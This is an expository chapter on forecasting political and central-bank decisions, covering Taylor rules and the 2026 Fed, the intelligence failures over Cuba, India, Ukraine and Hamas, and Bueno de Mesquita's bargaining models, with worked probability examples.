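Central banks are another good case. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), normally decides eight times a year whether to raise, lower or hold its main interest rate, the federal funds rate. It has the same legal goals each time, and much of the data it uses is public. Economists call a formula that links such decisions to the state of the economy a *reaction function*.

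The best known comes from the economist John Taylor. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed that

interest rate = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2,

where p is inflation over the past year and y is the percentage by which national output is above or below its trend. If inflation is 2% and output is on trend, the formula gives 4%. Each extra point of inflation adds 1.5 points, so the interest rate rises by more than inflation does.

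Taylor offered the rule as an example of good policy and noted that it also fitted what the Fed had done from 1987 to 1992 remarkably well. The main exception was in 1987, when the Fed cut interest rates after the stock market crashed. He didn't expect officials to follow the rule mechanically. A close fit to about six years of past decisions is also weak evidence that the rule can forecast later ones.

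For a recent test, take the Fed's meeting of September 2026. Irwin (2026), in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*, gives the latest inflation figure as 3.3%, on the Fed's preferred measure, which leaves out food and energy. If output is on trend, the rule gives

3.3 + 0 + 0.5 × (3.3 − 2) + 2 = 5.95%.

The Fed raised its target range by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75% and 4%. The rule correctly predicted an increase, but the rate it gave was about two points too high.

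Part of the gap comes from the 2 at the end of the formula, which is Taylor's figure for the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Using 1 instead lowers the result to 4.95%. The Federal Reserve's July report to Congress, *Monetary Policy* (2026), uses survey estimates of this rate and replaces output with unemployment. Its versions of the rule gave rates only slightly above the actual range for the first quarter. Two forecasters using "the Taylor rule" can therefore disagree by a percentage point or more.

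The Fed also moves slowly. In January, according to the *Monetary Rules Report* (2026), a newsletter, the original rule gave 3.94%, a little above the actual range of 3.50% to 3.75%. By late July the same newsletter had it at 6.01%, and the range hadn't changed. Economists often allow for this by averaging the rule with the existing rate. With a weight of 85% on the midpoint of the old range, the forecast for September becomes

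0.85 × 3.625 + 0.15 × 5.95 ≈ 3.97%,

which is only about a tenth of a point above the midpoint of the range the Fed chose. One good result proves little, but the general point has better support. Crawley, Goodwin and colleagues (2026), in *Double Inertia, Taylor Rules, and Monetary Policy Gradualism*, compare a standard rule of this kind with one that also makes the pace of change adjust gradually. Theirs explains more than twice as much of the variation in rate changes over recent decades. The Fed's last move is therefore a guide to its next, even after allowing for inflation and output.

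A reaction function should also be judged against other forecasts. Traders bet on the Fed's decisions through futures contracts, whose prices imply an expected interest rate. *Real-time Taylor rules and the federal funds futures market* (1998), a Chicago Fed study, compares Taylor rules with these futures from 1987 to 1997. A Taylor rule did about as well as the futures when it used revised economic data, but forecasters don't have revised data when they make their predictions. With the data available at the time, even the best rule's errors were about 50% larger than those of the futures.

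Interest-rate futures can miss badly too. When Donald Trump nominated Kevin Warsh to chair the Fed in January 2026, they implied two quarter-point cuts during the year, according to GDN Online. Taylor's rule already gave a rate slightly above the actual one, and in March the Philadelphia Fed's *Monetary Policy Benchmarks* (2026) showed the rule's rate rising to a peak at the end of the year. The rule got the direction right, but partly by luck, because some of the rise in inflation came from the Iran war pushing up energy prices, which the rule couldn't have predicted.

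The Fed usually leaves interest rates unchanged. It did so at six of its first seven scheduled meetings in 2026, including the one in late October. *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the vote at that meeting was 10–2. A forecaster who always predicted "no change" would have been right 86% of the time but would have missed the only change, the rise in September.

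The same problem affects research on the European Central Bank. Jansen and de Haan (2005), in *Is a word to the wise indeed enough?*, tested whether officials' comments predicted the bank's interest rate decisions in its early years. The comments did contain information, but they mostly reflected recent economic news, and simple Taylor rule models did better than models based on comments alone. On decisions that hadn't been used to build the models, those based on comments did no better than those based on economic data, and both kinds predicted accurately only when the bank left rates unchanged. Central banks have since used statements more deliberately to prepare markets, so comments may predict decisions better now.

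To forecast the Fed's next meeting, a forecaster should start from the futures price, since traders already know the Taylor rule and have heard the speeches. The rule is more useful for questions that markets don't price directly, such as what the Fed would do if inflation reached 6%. Even then, the forecaster needs to know what officials expect, because over two decades the Fed's decisions followed its own published projections more closely than the latest economic figures. For example, officials who think a jump in oil prices will soon pass may leave rates alone when the rule implies a large increase.

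### When the record stops helping

A new office can change a leader's decisions even if the leader's views stay the same. Lyndon Johnson voted against civil rights bills for 20 years while representing Texas in Congress, but as president he pushed through the Civil Rights Act of 1964. His convictions may have changed, or he may always have favoured civil rights but feared Texan voters. His early votes fit both explanations, and a forecaster in 1963 who relied on them alone would have wrongly expected him to oppose civil rights as president. His part in passing a weaker civil rights act in 1957, when he led the Senate's Democrats, was a better guide because by then he had national ambitions.

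Higher stakes can have the same effect. If the value of winning doubles for the two governments in the earlier example, their expected gains become 80 and 96. Both gains exceed the loss of 50 from attacking, so both governments now attack, though neither has done so before. A government that has given way in ten disputes over fishing rights has shown little about what it would do if a rival claimed one of its cities.

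Sometimes a leader's options change. The Federal Reserve notes that the 1993 Taylor rule gave interest rates far below zero during the pandemic. The Fed couldn't cut that far, so it stopped close to zero. A forecaster who applied the formula without checking which options existed would have predicted an impossible decision.

Outsiders often can't see which options a leader rejected. Suppose a president imposes sanctions after a border attack. Sanctions were the tougher choice if the advisers offered only sanctions or a protest letter, but the milder one if they offered only sanctions or air strikes. Newspapers report the sanctions, but the list of options may stay secret for decades. Interest rate decisions and votes in Congress avoid this problem because the alternatives are public.

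Other people also decide which choices a leader faces. If Congress expects a president to veto a bill, it may not pass it, so a president with very firm views can finish a term with few vetoes. Similarly, a chief executive known to refuse every takeover may receive no offers. A forecaster who counted only recorded refusals would think both leaders were easygoing.

Even when past choices are comparable, there may be very few of them. Suppose a leader has backed down in all three crises she has faced. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that she stands firm next time by adding one imaginary case of each outcome, then taking the share of cases in which she stood firm. This gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%. If she had backed down in all of 30 similar crises, the chance would be 1/32, or about 3%. The rule assumes that the forecaster knew nothing beforehand, so a good base rate from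 other leaders, where one exists, should replace the imaginary cases.

### When words and record conflict

Warsh's nomination gave forecasters a conflict of this kind. Trump had said the Fed's rate should be as low as 1%, and Warsh had recently spoken in favour of lower rates. But according to Fortune (2026), when Warsh was a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, he objected to some of the Fed's low-interest policies and often worried that inflation would soon rise. Morningstar's *What Kevin Warsh as Fed Chair could mean for US interest rates* quotes the economist Samuel Tombs, who reasoned that Warsh must have told Trump he favoured cuts, since Trump wouldn't have nominated him otherwise. Tombs thought Warsh's tougher instincts might return once he had the job.

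Bayes' rule shows why this was sensible. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that Warsh would put fighting inflation first. Let a record like his be four times as common among nominees who would do so as among those who wouldn't. Nearly anyone who wants the job will tell the president what he hopes to hear, so suppose that 80% of the first kind would speak in favour of cuts, and 95% of the second. The new odds are

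1 × 4 × (0.80/0.95) ≈ 3.4,

or a probability of about 77%. Ignoring his recent words altogether would give 80%, so they hardly matter. If he had said the same things with nothing to gain, they might have been six times as common among nominees who wouldn't put inflation first. The odds would then be 4/6, or a probability of 40%, and the words would outweigh the record.

(These numbers are invented, and multiplying the two ratios assumes that the record and the words are separate pieces of evidence.)

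In September the Fed voted unanimously to raise rates, although Trump had threatened to cut off many trade ties unless they came down. The decision fits Warsh's record, but it is weak evidence that the record predicts his choices. Investors expected the rise, and with inflation well above the Fed's 2% target, another chair might well have done the same. Before Warsh took office, the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that markets and economic realities would limit any new chair, a forecast that didn't depend on his preferences.

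Warsh's tone was more revealing than the rate rise. The economist Robin Brooks had expected a rise with one or two dissents and signs that no more would follow. In *I Was Wrong About Kevin Warsh*, Brooks (2026) admits that he got only the rise right. CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026) also describes Warsh's tough message, rather than the rise, as the surprise. Warsh could have softened that message to please Trump, but he chose not to.

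As a Fed governor, Warsh voted with the majority every time, mostly to hold rates or cut them, so his votes alone didn't show that he was tougher on inflation than his colleagues. The evidence that he was came from his speeches and his remarks in meetings. The conflict was therefore largely between his earlier statements and his later ones. The earlier statements deserved more weight because he wasn't then seeking a nomination from a president who wanted low rates.

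A leader's past decisions should usually count for more than their statements when those decisions were frequent and similar to the next one, and the leader now has something to gain from saying they will act differently. Statements deserve more weight when the leader has never held the office before, since there is no comparable record and governing parties keep most of their pledges. They also deserve more weight when something has happened that would make a change of course worthwhile. For example, if a party leader who has refused three coalition offers says she would accept a fourth, her statement is more believable if she has just lost her majority.

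## Incentives as the leader sees them

Leaders respond to *perceived incentives*, the gains and losses they believe they face, which can differ greatly from the real ones. In a mild example, finance chiefs made overly optimistic earnings forecasts that still led to real spending.

*Mirror-imaging* is assuming that another decision-maker weighs costs and benefits as the forecaster would. Being well informed doesn't prevent it, because a forecaster who has estimated the costs correctly may find it hard to believe that a leader advised by a whole government has misjudged them.

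### Politicians and their voters

Politicians often misjudge what their voters want, even though they have strong reasons to know. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), the political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 American state politicians about opinion in their districts on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans more than Democrats. One possible reason is that Republican citizens were especially likely to contact their legislators.

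In 2023, Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues reported the same bias in most of the 866 representatives they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues reported that year, from the same four countries, that politicians were hardly better than ordinary citizens at estimating public opinion and misjudged even their own parties' voters.

Suppose 55% of a district wants a higher minimum wage, but its representative thinks only 42% do, and she cares only about pleasing her district. A forecaster with a good poll will predict that she votes for the increase, but she will vote against it.

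Two field experiments help a forecaster judge whether a leader will learn what constituents think. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave randomly chosen legislators in New Mexico the results of a poll of their districts on a spending proposal. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their districts wanted, which suggests that perceptions of public opinion affect decisions. But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators data on their constituents' opinions, only 11% looked at it. Those who looked were no more accurate afterwards, so publishing a poll is evidently not enough to correct a politician's perceptions.

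These studies are good evidence that misperception is common, because the researchers didn't select politicians for having made surprising decisions. They are much weaker evidence of how often a leader misjudges something as large as a war.

### "It would cost them too much"

Forecasters often argue that a leader won't do something because it would be too costly. The argument usually runs:

1. The act would cost the leader more than it gained.
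2. The leader is rational.
3. Therefore the leader won't do it.

This doesn't follow, because premise 1 is about the real costs and a rational leader can respond only to the costs that he or she expects. The forecaster is also assuming something about each of the following:

- **Values.** The leader may care less about the cost, or more about the gain, than the forecaster would.
- **Beliefs.** The leader may expect a lower cost or a likelier success.
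- **Information.** Reports of the true cost may never reach the leader.
- **Audience.** The leader may be worrying about the reaction of people whom the forecaster hasn't considered.

Poor information often causes false beliefs, but forecasters need to check for each separately, because a leader with excellent reports can still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

Suppose a quick victory is worth 100 to a leader and a long war is worth −100. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance of a quick victory expects an attack to be worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−100), or −60, and predicts that the leader won't attack. But if the leader sees an 80% chance, he or she expects an attack to be worth +60 and attacks. The two agree about what each outcome is worth, and both reason correctly.

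The argument also leaves out the harm that could come from doing nothing. If the leader expects to lose 30 by waiting, perhaps because the neighbour is rearming, an attack looks better than waiting whenever the chance of a quick victory is above 35%. If the leader expected to lose nothing by waiting, the chance would have to be above 50%.

### The 1962 estimate on Cuba

In an estimate of the Soviet military build-up in Cuba issued on 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to place medium-range nuclear missiles there, because that would be a far greater risk than Soviet leaders had taken before. On 14 October, a spy plane photographed the missile sites.

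Sherman Kent, who was in charge of preparing such estimates, explains in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that his analysts knew how angrily Americans would react and assumed that Soviet leaders knew it too. He writes that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake."

The analysts were right about the American reaction, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October. But the analysts misjudged his beliefs. Kent suggests that Soviet leaders may have taken American setbacks at the Bay of Pigs, in Berlin and in Laos as signs of weakening resolve. If so, Khrushchev may have thought the risk was much smaller than the analysts did.

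Critics told Kent that his staff should have looked at the world through Soviet eyes. He replied, with some irritation, that this is the first rule of the trade and that they had tried. He also describes an intelligence service that recruited former communists to play the Kremlin. They produced impeccable Marxist solutions that no actual Soviet leader would have considered. (Later tests of role thinking, or trying alone to imagine another person's decision, have also been discouraging.)

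### India's nuclear tests

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998, less than two months after a coalition led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office. American intelligence agencies gave no warning. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, notes that the BJP's manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Fair, a South Asia specialist, argues that the party had so often said it intended to test that, at most, the timing should have been a surprise.

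The CIA's director asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong. According to the CIA (1998) transcript of his press conference, Jeremiah said that intelligence officers and policymakers had assumed the BJP "would behave as we behave". They thought of a party platform as something politicians announce before an election and don't necessarily carry out. They also couldn't see why India would give up economic benefits in order to test.

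India's leaders almost certainly knew about those costs. ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, notes that US law required immediate economic sanctions. The leaders evidently thought the tests were worth it, so the Americans had mainly misjudged what those leaders valued.

Analysts in Washington were thinking about how foreign governments and investors would react, but India's leaders also had a domestic audience. Kampani (1998) argues that domestic factors explain India's change of nuclear policy better than security concerns do. Jeremiah noted that the BJP's previous government had lasted only 13 days. Its new coalition had 14 parties, so the BJP had reason to act quickly.

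It was reasonable to expect restraint. India hadn't tested since 1974, and the new prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, had a reputation as a moderate. In late 1995, American agencies detected preparations for a test, and many observers believe that American protests persuaded India to call it off. When American officials raised the subject again in spring 1998, Indian leaders replied that they were reviewing their security policy and were unlikely to do anything sudden. Some may have been sincere, since few people knew about the plan. Jeremiah blamed American failings and Indian secrecy about equally.

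Analysts who knew that governing parties keep most of their pledges would have taken the manifesto more seriously. But it set no date and didn't mention a test. In April 1998, a sensible forecast might have been a good chance of a test during the government's term and a small chance in any particular month.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

When Russia massed troops near Ukraine in late 2021, most experts thought it wouldn't launch a full invasion. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, reviewed prominent forecasts from that winter and found that most relied on the "too costly" argument. Analysts expected a difficult occupation, severe sanctions and international isolation, all of which could weaken Vladimir Putin at home.

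Timofeev (2022), who had doubted that Russia would go to war with Ukraine, wrote *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict with Ukraine Would Never Happen* three weeks after the war began. He argued that the experts had correctly foreseen that a war would be enormously damaging for Russia but had failed to predict the decision to start one.

William Burns, then director of the CIA, told Congress in March 2022 that Putin had thought Ukraine was weak, Europe was distracted and the Russian economy could withstand sanctions (Michigan Public, 2022). In a later interview, Burns added that Putin believed his modernised army could win quickly (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2023). Putin had also convinced himself that he was losing his chance to control Ukraine, which would have made waiting look risky.

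Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Putin had probably anticipated many of the sanctions against Russia (transcript, *Senate Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing on Worldwide Threats*, 2022). She thought he hadn't expected Western governments to do so much to stop him from softening their effects, or so many private companies to leave Russia.

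These accounts come from American officials describing an adversary's thinking, so they need some support from what Russia did. Driedger and Polianskii note that Russia left large financial reserves in Western institutions, where governments froze them soon after the invasion. A government that expected this response would probably have moved the money first.

The forecasters therefore erred largely by misjudging Putin's beliefs, which were partly the result of poor information. Burns said that Putin had narrowed his circle to people who tended to tell him what he wanted to hear. Burns also agreed that only three or four of them knew about the invasion plan, so hardly anyone could challenge it.

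It is harder to say how much Putin's values mattered. Driedger and Polianskii argue that his government had grown steadily more willing to take risks, from the attack on Georgia in 2008 to the seizure of Crimea in 2014 and the invasion of 2022. But nobody had measured that trend before the invasion, and it is easier to see now that we know how it ended. A leader who expects an easy victory can also behave exactly like one who will accept almost any loss to win. This identification problem affects all inference from past choices.

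### Why French and American assessments differed

French intelligence saw the same Russian troops as American intelligence did but interpreted their presence differently. *Diplomacy at All Costs* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025) reports how French officials explained the difference. They couldn't establish for themselves what Russia intended. American officials insisted that an attack was imminent but wouldn't share how they knew, and the French remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. The United States had also ruled out sending troops, which may have made its warnings less convincing.

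France had other reasons to be less prepared. Its intelligence services had concentrated for years on terrorism in Africa. Its diplomats were deeply involved in talks on the Minsk agreements, which were meant to settle the earlier fighting in eastern Ukraine. They tended to interpret Russian pressure as a way to win concessions in those talks.

Lacking evidence of Putin's intention, French analysts relied on their estimate of what an invasion would cost Russia. Sweijs and colleagues found that officials thought Putin would reason as they did. After the invasion, General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said the Americans had been right to predict it. The French services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options, according to The Washington Times (2022).

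French analysts first thought that the Russian troops weren't ready for intense fighting. In January 2022, after the Americans and British shared more intelligence, French officers concluded that Russia could control Ukraine within days, but they still thought a war would be too damaging for Putin. Sanctions would have hurt in either case, but a war of a few days should have looked much less damaging than a long one, and they should have revised their forecast accordingly.

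France and Russia may also have learned opposite lessons from the seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its aftermath. The French thought these events had shown Russia that large conventional forces weren't the best way to get what it wanted. One French diplomat now thinks Russia probably concluded that it could go further without provoking a strong Western response.

Putin's public statements gave some warning. In July 2021 he published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and in December he demanded that NATO pull its forces back to where they had been in 1997. Some French officials became more suspicious after the essay, while others thought it was meant to bolster his claim to Crimea. French officials saw the demands as unrealistic, and at least one senior officer thought they were an opening bid in a negotiation.

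French officials also trusted what Russian diplomats told them. A French officer thinks some of those diplomats sincerely believed there would be no large invasion. Because so few people knew about the plan, a diplomat's sincerity was almost useless as evidence. The same was true of some Indian assurances in 1998.

Fear may also have played a part. *Blinded by Bias* (2025), the wider study by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), describes Western officials who remembered fearing war yet being convinced that Putin wouldn't go that far, and calls this denial. Denial differs slightly from mirror-imaging, since someone in denial avoids a conclusion because it is painful, but both lead to the same forecast.

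The Americans had intelligence about Putin's plan itself, so they didn't have to work out his decision from his incentives. Burns recalled telling Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, before the invasion that Putin meant to strike from the Belarusian border and seize an airport near Kyiv. American officials were less accurate about what would happen next. Good Morning America reported that Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted that "we made some assumptions about his assumptions" that proved very flawed. American officials had underestimated both Ukraine's resistance and the Russian army's problems.

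Overrating the Russian army may have made the invasion easier to predict, since Putin overrated it too. A forecaster who foresaw how hard Ukraine would fight, and assumed that Putin also foresaw it, would have been even more confident that he wouldn't attack.

### Hamas's attack on Israel

On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack that killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. The Israeli military published summaries of its inquiries into the attack in February 2025. According to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), the military had assumed that Hamas did not want a large-scale war and was not preparing for one. According to PBS's *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7 and says it underestimated Hamas*, the military also wrongly believed that Hamas was more interested in governing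 Gaza than in fighting Israel.

Israeli officers thus misjudged Hamas's values. They also misjudged its beliefs, thinking that an 11-day war in May 2021 had deterred it. The investigators concluded that the war had encouraged Hamas, DW reported, because it had won support in the region without facing a major ground operation. Israeli calculations of Hamas's losses would have missed that support. In 2022 Hamas's political leader, Ismail Haniyeh, wrote to its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, that Israel's destruction was a realistic prospect, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*.

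Israel's intelligence agencies had obtained Hamas's invasion plan, which they called "Jericho Wall". JNS dates this to 2022, and Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* dates it to 2018. In both accounts, officers dismissed the plan as unrealistic. Shortly before the attack, an intelligence sergeant warned senior officers by email that the plan was no longer only on paper. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes a lieutenant colonel's response to the sergeant's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me."

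The officers' two main assumptions were that Hamas didn't want a war and that it couldn't carry out its plan, and each made evidence against the other easier to dismiss. If Hamas didn't want a war, the plan was probably a fantasy or a way of impressing its own members, and if it couldn't carry out the plan, its hostility hardly mattered. Someone who doubted both assumptions would have found the same documents alarming. Lappin reports in *‘There was no focal point on Oct. 7’* that Israeli intelligence considered Hamas pragmatic and aware of the damage a war would do, and that nobody asked what would follow if this was wrong.

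Hamas's public behavior gave conflicting evidence of its intentions. It said it wanted a ceasefire while it secretly prepared to attack, and it stayed out of the fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad in August 2022 and May 2023. But in December 2022, Sinwar told a rally that Hamas would come at Israel in a roaring flood. Hamas had threatened Israel for decades, so one more speech was weak evidence. The detailed plan was much stronger evidence, because a group that was only trying to sound fierce had less reason to write one and keep it secret.

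Israeli intelligence's ignorance of Hamas made the assumptions harder to correct. The investigators found that it had become less familiar with its enemy's culture, religion, language and history, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). In November 2025, a panel led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed 25 of the military's inquiries and interviewed about 80 officials. The panel concluded that a lack of information didn't cause the surprise, according to Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*.

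One reason for caution is that the military was investigating itself. Officers may find it easier to admit to a misconception everyone shared than to particular decisions, and the inquiries didn't examine the role of political leaders. Still, the documents and emails date from before the attack, so hindsight couldn't have shaped them.

Israeli analysts had good reason to think that a war would be disastrous for Hamas. Israel's response devastated Gaza and killed both Haniyeh and Sinwar. As in Ukraine, the forecasters judged the consequences of a war better than they predicted the decision to start it.

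### The forecasts that nobody remembers

People study these cases because the forecasts failed. When analysts predict that a leader will hold back and the leader does, there is no inquiry, and usually no news story. Four famous failures therefore can't show how often such forecasts fail.

Jeremiah made this point, saying that the agencies' many successes made the exception so glaring. Kent claimed that his office had correctly predicted foreign governments' behaviour in hundreds of cases. He was defending his own staff and gave no count of their errors, but he was probably right that most forecasts of restraint succeed. India did call off its test in 1995. Russia also massed troops near Ukraine in April 2021, and forecasts that it wouldn't invade then were correct.

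The same problem affects advice drawn from the failures. Driedger and Polianskii conclude that the better forecasts of 2022 considered many causes and stated their assumptions explicitly. This advice is sensible, but it is based on one event that most forecasters got wrong. If Putin had sent his troops home, the forecasters most confident that he would not invade would have had the best scores.

Suppose analysts judge in 100 crises that an attack would do more harm than good, and the leader attacks anyway in five of them. The table gives the average Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 2, for someone who makes the same forecast in all 100.

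| Forecast of an attack | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.098 |
| 5% | 0.095 |
| 30% | 0.220 |

Someone who always says 1% does almost as well as someone who knows the true rate, while an alarmist who always says 30% does much worse. Kent also had a practical objection to alarmism, which was that an estimator who always predicts the worst will either lose the audience's attention or frighten it into a bad decision.

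But the score gives every crisis equal weight. A government that fails to prepare for one of the five attacks may lose far more than it saves by staying calm in the other 95 crises. Forecasting 1% instead of 5% hardly changes the average score, but it could determine whether evacuation plans and stocks of ammunition are worth paying for.

### How far to raise the forecast

A forecaster can allow for misperception by considering separately what the leader would do with and without it. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a leader greatly underestimates the cost of attacking. If so, the chance of an attack is 60%. If not, it is 2%. The overall chance is

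0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.078,

or about 8%. Allowing for misperception has made an attack about four times as likely as the 2% that the "too costly" argument gives, but the leader will still probably hold back. Even if the chance of misperception were 30%, the forecast would be only about 19%. With these numbers, the forecaster would have to be about 83% sure that the leader had misjudged the cost before an attack became the likelier outcome.

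The difference between 2% and 8% matters more as evidence accumulates. Suppose the leader moves field hospitals to the border, and this is five times as likely before an attack as before a bluff. By Bayes' rule, a forecast of 8% rises to 30%, and a forecast of 2% rises to 9%. After a second, independent sign of the same strength, the forecasts are 68% and 34%. Both forecasters interpreted the same evidence in the same way, but only the one who started at 8% now thinks an attack is more likely than not. A forecaster who started at zero, on the grounds that a rational leader would never attack, would still be at zero.

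Misperception can also stop a leader from acting. A legislator who overestimates opposition among her voters may refuse to support a popular bill. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure of a decision because it would obviously benefit the leader. If there is a 10% chance that the leader sees things differently, and in that case only a 40% chance that the leader makes the decision, the forecast should fall to 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40, or about 90%.

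The figure of 10% for misperception is invented, and a forecaster has to estimate it for each leader. The cases suggest a higher figure when the leader hears from only a few people who depend on his favour, as Putin did. They also suggest a higher one when a rival recently responded weakly to something similar, or seemed to, as Khrushchev may have thought after the Bay of Pigs and as Hamas thought after 2021. A leader who believes time is running out may also accept worse odds without misjudging anything.

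These signs come from failed forecasts, so they may be just as common among leaders who hold back. Many autocrats have timid advisers and never invade another country. The signs justify raising a forecast from 2% to perhaps 10% until someone counts how often they appear among leaders who act and among those who don't. Anything much higher should depend on direct evidence of what the leader is preparing to do.

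## Combining the incentives of many actors

A forecaster who understands a leader's incentives perfectly can still get the outcome wrong, because other people usually influence it. A prime minister who wants no carbon tax may accept one to keep a coalition together. Some political scientists therefore estimate a few numbers for everyone involved in a dispute and use them to calculate a predicted outcome.

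### Position, influence and salience

Most of these models use three numbers for each actor, who may be a person, a party or a country. *Position* is the outcome the actor argues for, *influence* is the actor's ability to sway others, and *salience* is the priority the actor gives the issue. Incentives enter the models through position and salience. A minister whose voters drive long distances will probably argue for a low fuel tax, and will fight harder for it if the next election looks close.

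Suppose four actors are deciding on a carbon tax, and each wants a different rate per tonne. Each actor's weight is its influence multiplied by its salience.

| | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | $0 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Finance minister | $40 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
| Coalition partner | $70 | 80 | 0.6 | 48 |
| Environment minister | $100 | 40 | 0.8 | 32 |

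The simplest forecast is the *weighted mean*, which is the average position after counting each actor in proportion to its weight:

The average of 0, 40, 70 and 100, weighted by 50, 54, 48 and 32 respectively, is 8,720/184 ≈ 47.4.

Another is the *weighted median*, the position at which the running total of weights, counted from the lowest position, passes 92, half of 184. The prime minister's weight is 50, and adding the finance minister's brings the total to 104, so the median is the finance minister's position, $40.

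The mean suits a negotiation in which everyone gives some ground. The median suits a vote if each actor prefers whichever option is closer to its own position. The actors who want more than $40 have a combined weight of 80 and the one who wants less has 50, so neither side can outvote the rest. With preferences like these, their majority votes can't cycle like those of the three cabinet factions in the earlier example. One of those factions preferred both an immediate election and a full term to an election in between.

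Errors in the inputs also affect the two forecasts differently. If the environment minister demanded $200 instead of $100, the mean would rise to about $65 and the median would stay at $40, so a forecaster has to check whether an extreme position is sincere before using the mean. But if the prime minister's influence were 50 instead of 100, the mean would rise only to $55, while the median would rise from $40 to $70.

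### When one actor challenges another

Bueno de Mesquita's original forecasting model adds threats to these three inputs. Each actor considers whether to demand that a rival adopt its position. To decide, it compares the *expected utility* of challenging the rival with that of leaving the rival alone (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011, *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*). Expected utility is the average value of the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is.

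If actor A challenges actor B, A's expected utility is

s × [p × U(win) + (1 − p) × U(lose)] + (1 − s) × U(win).

Here, s is B's salience, which the model also treats as the chance that B resists. A wins with probability p if B resists, and certainly if B doesn't. Each U is the value A puts on a result.

If A does nothing, its expected utility is

q × U(no change) + (1 − q) × [t × U(better) + (1 − t) × U(worse)].

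The chance that B stays put is q, which the model sets at 0.5 unless the forecaster has better evidence. If B moves, t is the chance that the move helps A. The model assumes that voluntary moves are towards the weighted median, so the forecaster can often work out t from the positions.

Suppose the coalition partner, at $70, is considering challenging the prime minister, at $0. We can estimate p, the partner's chance of winning, by multiplying each actor's weight by how much closer it is to one side than to the other. This follows the formula in Bueno de Mesquita's later model, with distance in dollars standing in for utility. The finance minister is $10 closer to the partner, and the environment minister is $70 closer. The partner's side has 48 × 70 + 54 × 10 + 32 × 70, or 6,140, and the prime minister has 50 × 70, or 3,500. So p is 6,140/9,640, or about 64%.

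Let the partner value winning at 100, losing at 0 and no change at 50. The prime minister is on the other side of the median, so any voluntary move would help the partner, and t is 1. Let such a move be worth 70. The two expected utilities are then

challenge: 0.5 × (0.64 × 100 + 0.36 × 0) + 0.5 × 100 = 82

no challenge: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60.

The partner should challenge. But if the prime minister held the same opinion of the tax and gave it top priority, with a salience of 1, resistance would be certain and the partner's chance of winning would fall to 47%. A challenge would then be worth only 47, so the partner would do better to wait.

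The model repeats this calculation for both actors in every pair. Each actor also estimates how its rival sees the same choice, so every pair needs four calculations. An actor can misjudge its rival and start a conflict as a result. Actors who concede change their positions, and the model then repeats the calculations.

Salience is a convenient but imperfect measure of the chance that someone will resist. They may care deeply about an issue and still give way at once because they expect to lose.

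### A later model with unknown opponents

In Bueno de Mesquita's newer model, the Predictioneer's Game, actors don't know what kind of opponent they face. A *hawk* would rather coerce a rival than compromise, even if it suffers some losses in doing so, while a *dove* would rather compromise. A *retaliatory* actor fights back against coercion, while a *pacific* one gives in. That makes four possible types for each actor and 16 combinations for each pair.

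Actors start with even odds on each trait and revise them by Bayes' rule as they see what the rival does. Suppose hawks reject a reasonable compromise 90% of the time and doves 30% of the time. After one rejection, the chance that the rival is a hawk rises from 50% to 75%.

The newer model also needs a fourth input, *flexibility*, which runs from 0 for an actor who refuses any compromise to 100 for one who would accept anything to get a deal. Bueno de Mesquita also calls it resolve, although a higher score means less resolve. Actors take a proposal seriously, and it counts towards the forecast, if its distance from their own position is smaller than their flexibility. If the coalition partner's flexibility is 60, the finance minister's $40 counts because it is $30 away, but the prime minister's $0 doesn't because it is $70 away. Proposals imposed by successful coercion also count. The forecast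 is the weighted mean of the proposals that count, smoothed over neighbouring rounds.

Each pair of actors plays two games per round, one in each direction, so four actors play 12 games and 17 actors play 272. The actors look only one round ahead because nobody in a real negotiation knows how many rounds there will be. Play stops when another round would leave the actors worse off on average. Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges that some of these rules are arbitrary and that other people could reasonably choose different ones.

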